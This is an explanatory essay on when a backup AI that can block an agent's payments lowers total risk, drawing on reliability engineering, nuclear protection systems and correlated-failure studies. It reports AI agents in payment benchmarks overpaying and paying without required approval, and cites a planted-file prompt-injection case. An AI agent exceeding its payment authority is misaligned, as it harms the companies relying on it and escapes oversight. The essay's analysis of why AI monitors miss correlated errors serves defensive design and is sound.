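# When adding an independent backup AI reduces risk and when it compounds it

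## What a backup AI does and what independence means

A backup AI is a second system with the power to block, stop or take over from the one doing the work. The idea is much older than AI. Nuclear plants have second shutdown systems, airliners have second computers, and engineers have argued for decades about how much safety the second one adds. The question matters again because companies now hand real tasks and real money to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that act through software tools as well as producing text. How well a backup AI guards against an agent's failures depends heavily on whether the two fail on the same occasions.

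Suppose a company uses an AI agent, the primary, to pay supplier invoices. The primary reads each invoice, checks it against the order and sends the money. The company then adds a second AI, the backup, which sees every payment before it goes out and can refuse it. An override is any act by which the backup's decision prevails over the primary's. Here the backup overrides the primary by refusing a payment. In other settings, it could halt the primary or do the primary's job.

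The errors such a backup would have to catch are fairly mundane. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four leading models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had authority to pay two suppliers instalments of $6,720 and $4,760. In five of eight attempts, it paid the full remaining balances of $19,200 and $13,600, which is $21,320 too much. On nine tasks that needed sign-off, three of the four models made payments 41 times without approval or for the wrong amount. On another task, all four charged a customer twice for the same fees.

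In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. (Their company also runs the gateway they used to test the models.) Of 960 runs, 175 failed. The main cause was paying twice in 55 of these and paying more than the listed price in another 55. The three best models each passed 79 of 80 tasks and made no payment errors. A backup watching one of these models would almost always be checking correct payments, where its only possible mistake would be to block one.

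A backup can fail in two ways. It can miss an error, such as the primary sending the suppliers $32,800 instead of $11,480. It can also intervene falsely, by blocking a genuine invoice that the primary is paying correctly. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call these failures of omission and of commission. A backup lowers total risk only if it prevents more harm than its false interventions add.

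A legitimate action can be hard to tell from an attack. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a design for a checker of agents' actions, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a file and pay the electricity bill in it. The agent proposes to send €156.90 to an account number it took from the file. This could be an attack, since a planted file is a good way to redirect a payment. The checker allows the payment only after establishing that the file is a plain bill with no instructions aimed at the AI, that the amount and account match it, and that the user asked for a payment based on the file. A cruder rule, such as refusing any account number that comes from a file, would have blocked the payment.

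A backup can be allowed to block payments with little risk because a payment has a safe state, meaning a condition the system can enter without doing serious harm. A blocked payment waits until a person looks at it in the morning. The block has to come before the transfer settles because, as Chen and colleagues point out about the payment system they used, revising the agent's answer afterwards does not bring the money back. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) report the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's point that a safe state is a condition of the thing under control, not of the computer controlling it. For invoices, the safe state is money still in the account, so shutting down the agent one second after it has sent the transfer does not restore that state.

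### Three ways to arrange the systems

At Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in Britain, two protection systems monitor the reactor, and either can shut it down on its own. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two arrangement. The first system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, and its designers had to show that it would fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs to be shut down. The second is hard-wired and much simpler. A demand is missed only if both systems fail to respond, but either system can also shut the reactor down unnecessarily.

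In a monitored architecture, one channel does all the work. A second, usually simpler, channel monitors it and can only raise an alarm, after which other systems ignore the working channel's output. As Littlewood and Rushby put it, the monitor turns "malfunction" into "loss of function". Only the monitor can cause a false intervention in this design, because the working channel cannot raise an alarm.

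The third arrangement is voting. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification, the programs all run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer.

The invoice backup is a monitored architecture, in which the primary pays and the backup can only refuse. A backup that could also correct the amount and send the payment itself would need to be good at paying invoices as well as spotting bad ones. In either case, the logic is the same as at Sizewell B, since harm gets through only when the primary errs and the backup fails to act on that same payment.

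Much of the evidence about separate systems failing together comes from programs written to vote, and only part of it applies to a backup with an override. The main point that applies comes from *Modelling software design diversity*, in which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) argue that the basic problem for every arrangement is the chance of two versions failing on the same demand, and that voting only adds details. Two of those details matter here. When two of three voting programs fail but give different wrong answers, their disagreement is a warning, whereas a backup that answers only "allow" or "block" can miss a bad payment only by answering "allow", and gives no sign that it has done so. In a three-way vote, the other two programs can also outvote one program's false alarm, but nothing can outvote an overriding backup. A low failure rate for a voting group is therefore very weak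 evidence of how often a lone backup would block good payments.

The programs in a vote also all do the same job, while a backup can do a smaller one. To catch the overpayments in *Bank-World*, the backup only has to compare the amount going out with the amount approved.

### Statistical independence

Two failures are statistically independent when knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. In symbols:

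P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(backup fails)

Suppose the primary makes a dangerous error on one payment in 1,000, and the backup misses one dangerous error in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a bad payment gets through both with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or once in a million payments. Two fairly ordinary systems have produced an extraordinary one. (Three such systems in a majority vote would do slightly worse, at about three in a million, because any of three pairs can outvote the program that is right.)

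Assuming that two systems fail independently is attractive because it reduces the testing needed to demonstrate high reliability. According to Littlewood and colleagues, for a system that responds to separate demands, 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure, and one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. By the same rule, one in a million would take roughly 4.6 million. If the two systems fail independently, their failure rates can be multiplied, so showing a rate of one in 1,000 for each supports the one-in-a-million claim with only a few thousand tests of each system.

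But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the systems fail independently. Over a million payments, the primary in this example makes 1,000 dangerous errors. How many get through depends on the share of those errors that the backup misses, which is its conditional miss rate. Under independence, that share is one in 1,000, the same as the backup's miss rate on errors in general, and one bad payment gets through. If the primary's errors are harder for the backup to detect and it misses one in ten of them, 100 get through. The backup may have performed equally well in testing in both cases if its testers used a broad mix of made-up errors rather than the primary's own.

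Individual failure rates therefore don't determine how often two systems fail together. If each fails once in 1,000, the joint rate could be anything from zero, if they never fail together, to one in 1,000, if they always do. Littlewood and Rushby say that it would be plainly wrong to claim one in a million, the rate if failures were independent, and that the real figure will generally be higher. Littlewood and colleagues note that a pair would be even safer than an independent pair if the second system were especially reliable in the situations where the first is especially likely to fail.

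Littlewood and Rushby allow multiplication for one kind of backup, a checker so simple that engineers can plausibly argue it contains no faults at all. They multiply the primary's failure rate by the probability that the checker has any fault, rather than by how often the checker fails. That probability does not vary from case to case, so it stays the same when the primary hits a hard case. In their example, the primary fails once in 1,000 demands and assessors put a 1% probability on the checker having a fault, which multiplies to one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both at once, giving a total of about two in 100,000. That is twenty times worse than one in a million, but it can be defended. A rule that compares two amounts might qualify for this treatment, but a second language model would not, because nobody can verify its behaviour line by line.

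### Different builders, different owners

People also use "independent" in two senses that aren't directly about probabilities. Independence of design means that different people built the two systems. Independence of organisation means that the people responsible for the check do not answer to the people responsible for the work.

Littlewood and colleagues describe how early users of N-version programming understood independence in the design sense. It meant mainly that the teams did not talk to each other while they wrote their programs. Early users expected this to make the programs fail independently, but it did not, because separate builders tend to make the same mistakes. The teams were not completely separated either, since managers would send a correction to every team if one found a fault in the common specification. Some projects also forced differences on the teams, for example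 by making them use different programming languages, but this too concerns how the programs were built, which is a separate question from whether their failures coincide.

Organisational independence has the most elaborate rules. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies report on checks of the Space Shuttle's software, called independence the "most misunderstood" feature of such checking and split it into three parts. Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in the development and who, where possible, use their own tools, since a shared tool can hide an error from both them and the developers. This part overlaps with independence of design. Managerial independence lets the checkers choose what to examine and how, and financial independence means the developer does not control their budget. NASA's *SWE-141*, its current requirement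 for its most critical projects, has the same three parts and also rules out any checker that belongs to a company associated with the developer.

These rules address cases where a checker sees an error but is pressured to keep quiet, or loses funding before the finding is ready. But the US Air Force told the committee that the further the checkers are from the developers, the longer their findings take to arrive. The rules also cannot make a checker notice something that both it and the developer are inclined to overlook.

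In the invoice example, the company could buy its primary from one vendor and its backup from another, so that the two have different builders and owners. Both will still accept a forged invoice with a plausible account number if neither has a record of the supplier's real one. If a single team at the company instead writes both the paying agent and a ten-line rule that refuses any payment above the approved amount, the two share a builder and an owner, yet the rule would still have stopped every one of the $21,320 overpayments. Separate builders and owners may well make joint failures rarer, but they do not make failures statistically independent, and they are no substitute for measuring how often the backup misses the errors that this primary makes.

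### When the process cannot stop

Everything so far depends on payments being able to wait. Reactor designers take a similar idea further. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a reactor's protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or becomes disconnected. A company could do the same by requiring the backup's explicit approval for every payment, so that a crashed backup would only delay payments.

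An aircraft in flight has no equivalent. If a faulty flight computer is switched off, the aeroplane still has to be flown. Littlewood and Rushby observe of monitored designs that loss of function may itself be dangerous, so some larger system has to make up for it. Kopetz, whose terms Stolte and colleagues also report, calls a system fail-safe if it can detect a failure and quickly reach a safe state, and fail-operational if it must go on providing at least a minimal service.

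*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an example of what this requires of a backup. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary here was the human pilot, who was unconscious and could not respond to the alarm that had already sounded in the cockpit. Cutting off the pilot's controls would not have stopped the fall, so the backup had to fly the aircraft.

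A backup also has to intervene in time. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule from states that are actually safe. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The backup has to act inside what *Certified Control* (2021), a design for autonomous vehicles, calls the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always regain control. This means acting on a prediction, before anything has visibly gone wrong. The earlier the backup acts, the more often it will take over from a primary that was about to correct itself.

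A backup without a safe state to fall back on therefore needs some of the primary's skill, which makes it more complex than the very simple checker whose reliability is easiest to argue for. How much skill it needs depends on the process. The F-16's system needed only one manoeuvre to hand a flying aircraft back to a pilot who was waking up. It did not have to finish the training flight or land.

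## The condition under which a backup lowers total risk

To decide whether a backup would prevent more loss than it causes, the company in the invoice example needs six quantities:

- *f* is the primary's rate of dangerous errors when it works alone, as a share of all payments.
- *f′* is that same rate once a backup exists. It can be higher than *f*, for instance if staff set up the primary less carefully because they trust the backup to catch its mistakes.
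- *m* is the conditional miss rate, the share of the primary's dangerous errors that the backup lets through.
- *g* is the rate of false interventions, the share of all payments that are correct but that the backup blocks anyway.
- *c1* is the average cost of a dangerous error that gets through.
- *c2* is the average cost of a false intervention.

Without a backup, the expected loss per payment is c1·f. With one, the company loses c1·f′·m to the errors that still get through and c2·g to the good payments that the backup holds up. The backup therefore lowers total risk only if

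c1(f − f′m) > c2·g

The left side is the harm that the backup prevents and the right side is the harm that it adds. (The backup also costs money to run, which the company can add to the right side.)

### A worked example

Suppose the primary makes a dangerous error on one payment in 10,000 and each error costs $1,000. The backup misses 40% of these errors and wrongly blocks 0.4% of payments. Its presence does not change how often the primary errs, so f′ equals f. A wrongly blocked payment costs $5 if a clerk can clear it in a few minutes, or perhaps $20 if it also leads to late fees and a phone call from an annoyed supplier. Over 100,000 payments, the losses are:

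| | No backup | Backup, false block costs $5 | Backup, false block costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors that get through | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Loss from those errors | $10,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Correct payments blocked | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Loss from those blocks | $0 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Total loss | $10,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Loss per payment | $0.10 | $0.06 | $0.12 |

With the same accuracy, the backup cuts the risk by 40% in one case and raises it by 20% in the other. It breaks even when a false block costs $15.

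This backup blocks about 67 good payments for every bad one it catches. A dangerous error costs $1,000, which is 200 times as much as a $5 false block, so the company could accept up to 200 false blocks per catch. If each false block cost $20, the company could accept only 50 per catch, and this backup would exceed that limit.

The conditional miss rate can also determine whether a backup lowers total risk. Suppose a false block costs $20 and, in tests on a mix of made-up errors, the backup misses only 5%. The company would expect to lose 8.5 cents per payment, compared with 10 cents without the backup, so it would install the backup. But if the backup actually misses 40% of this primary's errors, the expected loss is 12 cents. When a false block costs $20, the backup reduces the expected loss only if it misses fewer than 20% of the primary's errors.

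A better primary makes a backup harder to justify. If the company upgrades to a model that errs dangerously once in 100,000 payments, the loss without a backup falls to 1 cent per payment. Keeping the old backup would raise it to 2.4 cents, because false blocks, at $5 each, cost 2 cents per payment however good the primary is. The break-even point is one dangerous error in 30,000 payments. The best models in the payment benchmark by Chen and colleagues made no payment errors, but 80 tasks are far too few to tell whether a model's dangerous error rate is above or below that point.

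Littlewood and Rushby find the same imbalance in reactor protection. A reactor rarely needs an emergency shutdown, and that rarity reduces the risk from missed shutdowns but not the risk from unnecessary ones, which can happen at any time.

### Littlewood and Rushby's version

For monitored architectures such as the invoice backup, Littlewood and Rushby derive an upper limit on the risk:

risk ≤ c1(M1 + FA·PB1) + c2(M2 + FB2·PB2)

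The structure matches the simpler condition, with missed failures in the first bracket and false alarms in the second. Littlewood and Rushby calculate risk per unit of time and use the worst-case loss for each failure, but the same sum can also be calculated per payment and with average losses.

FA is the rate at which the working channel breaks a safety requirement, and it corresponds to f′. PB1 is the probability that the monitor contains any flaw that could make it miss such a failure. It replaces the conditional miss rate, which is a different kind of quantity. PB2 is the probability that the monitor contains a flaw that could make it raise a false alarm, and FB2 is how often it would raise false alarms if it had such a flaw.

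M1 and M2 account for the parts that the two channels share, such as a sensor that both read. M1 is the rate of failures that go unnoticed because a shared part is wrong, and M2 is the rate of false alarms that a shared part causes.

The shared part can easily matter more than the monitor's own quality. Suppose all the primary's dangerous errors are overpayments, and the backup is a short rule that refuses any payment above the approved amount. Both get that amount from the same order database, and wrong entries there cause a tenth of the overpayments. M1 is then one in 100,000 and FA is nine in 100,000. If there is a 1% chance that the rule contains a flaw, the limit on the loss from missed errors is about 1.1 cents per payment, down from 10 cents. More than nine-tenths of that 1.1 cents comes from the database, so proving the rule flawless would save less than a tenth of a cent per payment.

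Littlewood and Rushby also point out that the two kinds of flaw require different levels of evidence. A modest claim about missed failures, such as a PB1 of one in 1,000, gives a large reduction in risk. But false alarms are a new risk that the monitor introduces, so unless they do little harm, Littlewood and Rushby would want a PB2 as small as one in a million. A PB2 of about one in 1,000 is enough if testing shows that even a flawed monitor would raise false alarms at a rate of only about one in 1,000.

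### Multiplying without independent failures

FA·PB1 is a product of two probabilities, and multiplying the failure rates of two systems is usually a mistake because they tend to fail on the same occasions. Littlewood (2000) introduced a way to avoid this problem in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, and Littlewood and Rushby later worked it out in full. It is easiest to follow for two channels that can each shut down a plant.

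Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Either B contains a fault or it does not. If it contains none, it never misses, and the pair cannot fail. The pair can therefore fail only when A fails and B contains a fault:

P(pair fails) ≤ P(A fails and B contains a fault)

The sign is "at most" because a faulty B would still work on many of the occasions when A fails. Littlewood and Rushby ignore that benefit and assume that a faulty B fails every time A does, which is the worst possible dependence. The other step is to split the right-hand side:

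P(A fails and B contains a fault) = P(A fails) × P(B contains a fault)

This is valid because B's design determines whether B has a fault, so A's failure on a hard demand makes a fault in B no more or less likely.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares this to drawing balls from two urns. One urn holds every demand the plant could meet, and its black balls are the demands that A gets wrong. The other holds every program that B's developers might have written, and its black balls are the flawed programs. Writing B is a draw from the urn of programs, each emergency is a draw from the urn of demands, and neither draw affects the other. With two ordinary, complex programs, however, a single draw from the urn of demands determines whether each fails, so a hard demand can make both fail.

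One kind of dependence remains, in what an assessor should believe about the two channels. If A fails in testing because its developers misread the safety requirements, the assessor should worry that B's developers misread them too. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding to the product a probability, C, for causes that would defeat both channels at once.

In the example from the previous section, C is one in 100,000, which is half of the total. Improving the channels would not help much. If A failed only once in 10,000 demands and B had a one in 10,000 chance of a fault, the product would drop to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000.

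The value of C is partly a convention. Littlewood and Rushby took it from a limit recommended in British nuclear regulation for claims about common causes. They think the value for a pair with almost nothing in common could be as low as one in 10 million, but they use the larger regulatory figure to allow for any dependence they have overlooked.

### Sizewell B

This reasoning grew out of a dispute over reliability figures for the protection system at Sizewell B, which had to fail on no more than one demand in 10 million. The safety case could support a figure of one in 1,000 for the computerised system, and its claim for the hard-wired system was one in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives the required one in 10 million.

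Nobody assumed that the two systems would fail independently. As Littlewood reconstructs the argument, the hard-wired system was so simple that a one in 10,000 chance of failure seemed a very cautious claim, and the extra caution was supposed to compensate for any tendency of the two systems to fail together. Littlewood objects that caution and dependence are different kinds of thing, and that nobody can say there is enough caution without some idea of how strong the dependence is.

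Littlewood's alternative keeps the figure of one in 10,000 but uses it as the probability that the hard-wired system contains any design fault. Multiplying the two systems' probabilities then no longer requires the systems to fail independently. Engineers can also argue from logic and proof that a very simple device will never fail, whereas they could not credibly argue that a complex one fails once in a billion hours, because no feasible amount of testing would show it.

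There are two problems with carrying this over directly to the required one in 10 million. The first is that the allowance for common causes, C, is one in 100,000, which is a hundred times too large. By Littlewood and Rushby's more cautious sum, the target is therefore out of reach unless someone can argue for a much smaller C. The second problem is coverage. In a written answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the minister Michael Spicer explained that the computerised system would protect against all faults and the other system only against "the less unlikely faults". For a very unlikely fault, the plant would have only the computerised system, with its one in 1,000 chance of failure. That may be sensible, since such a fault might never happen, but the product of the two figures does not apply to it.

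British regulators still wanted a simple backup when they reviewed the design of a later reactor, the EPR. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that one of their four main concerns was the lack of simple, hard-wired technology to back up its highly computerised controls. The Office for Nuclear Regulation recorded that the designers dealt with its concerns about the overall layout partly by lowering the reliability they claimed for the computers and adding a non-computerised safety system. This is good evidence of what experienced assessors will accept, but it doesn't measure how often such pairs fail.

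### Why a large neural network does not qualify

To argue that a channel may be free of faults, Littlewood and Rushby would want a formal specification that captures the safety requirement, a proof that the software meets it, and tests with no failures. One test failure refutes the claim, and the developers have to replace the channel.

No large language model could pass, since nobody can prove that one meets such a specification. All four models tested in *Bank-World* also charged a customer twice for the same fees, so a backup built on any of them would certainly contain faults. PB1 is then 1, and the first half of Littlewood and Rushby's formula becomes c1(M1 + FA), which is the risk from the primary on its own. Such a backup may still be useful, like the one in the running example, which catches 60% of the primary's errors. But the formula gives a flawed monitor no credit for catching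 errors, so the company can count on those catches only if it has measured them on the kinds of errors its own primary makes.

More testing or training is unlikely to change this soon. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers can vouch for a critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they add that training a language model to suppress harmful outputs is "bound to be imperfect" because the model has huge numbers of individually rare defects. Such a defect may never appear in a general test but still appear regularly on the few payments that confuse the primary.

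Zhao and colleagues offer a weaker standard, which they call quasi-perfection. A quasi-perfect channel may contain faults, but it fails so rarely that it will probably never fail in its working life. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years, or 100 in all. For a 99% chance of meeting every one, it must fail on no more than about one demand in 10,000.

The invoice backup would face about 100 dangerous errors in a million payments, so it would need to miss no more than one in 10,000 of them. It misses 40%, which is 4,000 times that limit. Even for a much better AI backup, it would be hard to confirm that the miss rate was low enough, because the primary makes only one real error to test it on in every 10,000 payments.

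### The case for a simple rule, and its limit

A rule of a few lines can qualify, and it also has the advantage of seldom blocking anything by mistake. Suppose the rule refuses any payment above the approved amount, but only half of the primary's dangerous errors are overpayments. The rule misses the other half, so its conditional miss rate is 50%, worse than the AI backup's 40%. But suppose it wrongly blocks only one payment in 10,000, when someone has forgotten to record a price change. The loss per payment is then about 5 cents, whether a false block costs $5 or $20. With the AI backup, the loss is 6 cents if a false block costs $5 and 12 cents if it costs $20.

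The company could use both the rule and the AI backup, but the AI backup would then have to meet the condition with fewer errors left to catch. Those errors would cost 5 cents per payment, and the AI backup's false blocks, at $5 each, would cost 2 cents per payment. It would be worth adding only if it caught more than 40% of the remaining errors, which may be harder to catch than overpayments. At $20 each, its false blocks would cost 8 cents per payment, so adding it would increase the total loss even if it caught every remaining error.

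How much a backup lowers risk depends heavily on what it checks. Littlewood and Rushby advise against checking the working channel against its specification, because critical software usually meets its specification and the mistake is often in the specification. They recommend taking the monitored property from the argument that the whole system is safe. For invoices, checking that the total paid to a supplier never exceeds the total owed is better than checking that the agent followed its instructions, because it catches overpayments and double payments whatever their cause, including bad instructions.

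Even a rule that is always applied correctly may be a poor guide to harm. A check can correctly find that a payment matches the approved amount while the money goes to a fraudster's account. Littlewood and Rushby insist that the probability of perfection does not cover this problem. How well a rule tracks the real danger varies from case to case, so engineers have to estimate it as they would any other kind of reliability. In one airliner, a monitor that worked exactly as designed still raised an alarm at a critical moment because its designers had specified the wrong condition.

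The harder limit is that someone has to be able to write the rule. "Do not pay more than is owed" is easy to state. But Bloomfield and Rushby note that correct behaviour is hard to specify or check in general agents, which may do almost any task that a person does at a computer. No short rule can detect a misleading email to a supplier or a change that quietly weakens a program's security. Conventional software can still check some work that requires AI, but a guard that has to interpret a camera image will probably need AI itself.

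For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend AI checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are "demonstrably more reliable". As a general requirement, this is stricter than the risk condition. In the running example, the backup gets about 40 payments in 10,000 wrong and the primary only one. The backup is still well worth having, because nearly all its mistakes are false blocks that cost $5 each, and it catches most of the primary's expensive mistakes. Its overall accuracy matters much less than whether it makes the same mistakes as the primary.

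## Why separately built systems fail on the same cases

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether systems built by different people make different mistakes, as engineers once hoped. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program from the same specification. The program decides whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. To do this, it reads simulated radar echoes and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size.

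Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions only by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases, which they equated with about 20 years of real use. They compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

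The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about seven cases in 10,000, and the worst failed on fewer than one in 100. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

Some joint failures would happen by chance. To find out how many, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate and calculated the probability P that two or more of the 27 would fail on the same case if they failed independently. P comes to about 126 in a million, so the real count was ten times too high. They then measured the gap in standard deviations:

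z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

Here K, the number of joint failures, is 1,255 and n, the number of cases, is one million, which gives z = 100.51. Any z above 2.33 rejects independence with 99% confidence.

For a backup, the counts for particular pairs matter more than the total. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, from California, failed on fewer than one case in 1,000, but its failures included all 323 of version 8's. Assuming a backup catches an error whenever it gets the case right itself, version 20 would have had a conditional miss rate of 100% as a backup to version 8. Version 24, also from California, failed 260 times, never on the same case as version 8. Even version 22, which had the most failures (9,656), would have caught 89% of version 8's errors. Nobody could have picked the right backup for version 8 from the programs' failure rates or their authors' universities.

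### The shared faults

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. In one case, the specification required comparing two angles, and four students compared their cosines instead. That is correct in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding gave the wrong answer. The mistake caused each of the four programs to fail between 71 and 206 times, but it caused two or more of them to fail together only eight times.

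Another shared fault caused more failures to coincide. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases.

Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake. Knight and Leveson later reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated and sometimes sat in completely different parts of the programs, but were triggered by the same kind of input. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* analyzed 20 programs from a later NASA experiment and found that both related and unrelated errors caused them to fail together. Finding no common fault in two systems' designs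 is therefore weak evidence that they will fail on different cases.

### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They called the programming "casual" and the 200 acceptance tests too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that these programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The programs in one of those experiments, by John Kelly, had an average failure rate of 27%, although its test cases may have been unusually hard.

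The critics also pointed to a newer UCLA study of six flight-control programs. Its researchers had removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair. But counting identical faults doesn't show whether the programs fail independently. According to Knight and Leveson, the study had published no failure rates and had not tested independence. The critics praised its 64-page specification, compared with six pages for the launch program. Knight and Leveson thought the extra length made things worse, because the specification told the programmers which algorithms and variables to use, which left them little room to differ.

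A third complaint was that a group of programs that vote should count as having failed only if most of them give the same wrong answer, since different wrong answers would at least reveal a problem. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has also failed if it cannot produce an output when one is needed. The complaint does not apply to a backup that can only allow or block a payment.

The use of students is a fair worry, but it applies to UCLA too. One California participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program still failed on some of the same cases as the program of a Virginia student who had none.

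Knight and Leveson's position is stronger, mainly because other researchers got the same result. The NASA team, which included Kelly, tested its 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. Knight and Leveson also concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, and that nobody should rely on it in critical systems without more evidence. In 2026, researchers repeated their experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students.

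The size of the effect is more open to doubt. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, argues that the launch problem may be close to a worst case because of what he calls error masking. The program combines many conditions with "or", so if one condition is true, a mistake in another doesn't change the result. When all the other conditions are false, mistakes in several programs show up together. Bishop estimates that this alone could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred. But masking can't be the whole explanation, because NASA's programs also failed together, and they mostly did arithmetic, which leaves little room for masking.

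### Why hard cases are enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why separate development does not lead to independent failures. They imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given job, and measure the difficulty of each case x by θ(x), the share of those programs that would get x wrong.

Now pick two programs at random, with no contact of any kind between their authors. On a particular case x, each fails with probability θ(x), and one program's failure has no influence on the other's. The chance that both fail on x is therefore θ(x)². To get the chance that both fail on a case drawn at random, average θ(x)² over all the cases:

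P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of a typical program, so E[θ]² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. It is zero if every case is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the probability that both programs fail is higher than E[θ]².

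Eckhardt and Lee compare running two separately built systems to tossing two similar coins. In one set of conditions each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and in another 60%. If the conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%. Neither coin affects the other, but when one lands tails, the 60% conditions are more likely to be in effect, so the other is more likely to land tails too.

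The effect can be much larger with software. Suppose 1% of cases are hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard case and never fails on the rest. A single program then fails on one in 1,000 cases. Both programs fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of cases, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate of one in a million that independent failures would give. But the second program still gets 90% of the cases the first one fails on right.

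The answer depends heavily on how concentrated the difficulty is. In every row of this table, a single program fails once in 1,000 cases:

| Share of cases that are hard | Chance of failing on a hard case | Both fail | Failures that the second program catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | None |

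Programs that rarely fail are no more likely to fail independently, and may well be less likely to, if careful development removes the easy mistakes and leaves the ones that almost everybody makes. The invoice backup, which misses 40% of the primary's errors, would fall between the last two rows.

The model describes only the average pair, and real pairs vary widely, as version 8's very different partners show. It is also hard to use for prediction because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, estimating θ for even one case would take many separately written programs, and a normal project has one or two.

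### Making the second system different on purpose

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, both programs come from the same pool, so the same cases are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the developers use deliberately different methods, for example different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and the formula becomes:

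P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. If the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the pair would fail together less often than an independent pair.

Suppose three-quarters of the invoice primary's dangerous errors involve part-paid invoices and the rest involve duplicate invoices. The backup misses 50% of the errors on part-paid invoices and 10% of those on duplicates. Its conditional miss rate is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10%, or 40%, as in the running example. A backup with the opposite strengths, which misses 10% of the errors on part-paid invoices and 50% of those on duplicates, would miss only 20% of the primary's dangerous errors. In a test with equal numbers of both errors, both backups would miss 30%.

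If both backups wrongly block 0.4% of payments and each false block costs $5, choosing the second backup cuts the loss from 6 cents per payment to 4. If each false block costs $20, the loss falls from 12 cents to 10, the same as with no backup.

A company that knows only the 30% figure can still work out the worst case. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) developed a method for this in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, while studying a two-channel reactor protection system. They knew how often one channel's hardware failed on each type of emergency, but only the overall failure rate of the other channel's software. Their worst case assigns as many of the software's failures as possible to the type of emergency that the hardware handles worst, then to the next worst.

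For the invoices, the worst case is that all the backup's misses in the test were on part-paid invoices. It would then miss 60% of those errors and none of the duplicates, for a conditional miss rate of 45%. At $5 per false block, the company would lose 6.5 cents per payment, well below the 10 cents it loses without a backup, so it could add the backup without knowing how the misses are split between the two types of error. This calculation assumes that all part-paid invoices are equally hard. If the primary and the backup both struggle with the same few of them, the true rate could be higher than 45%.

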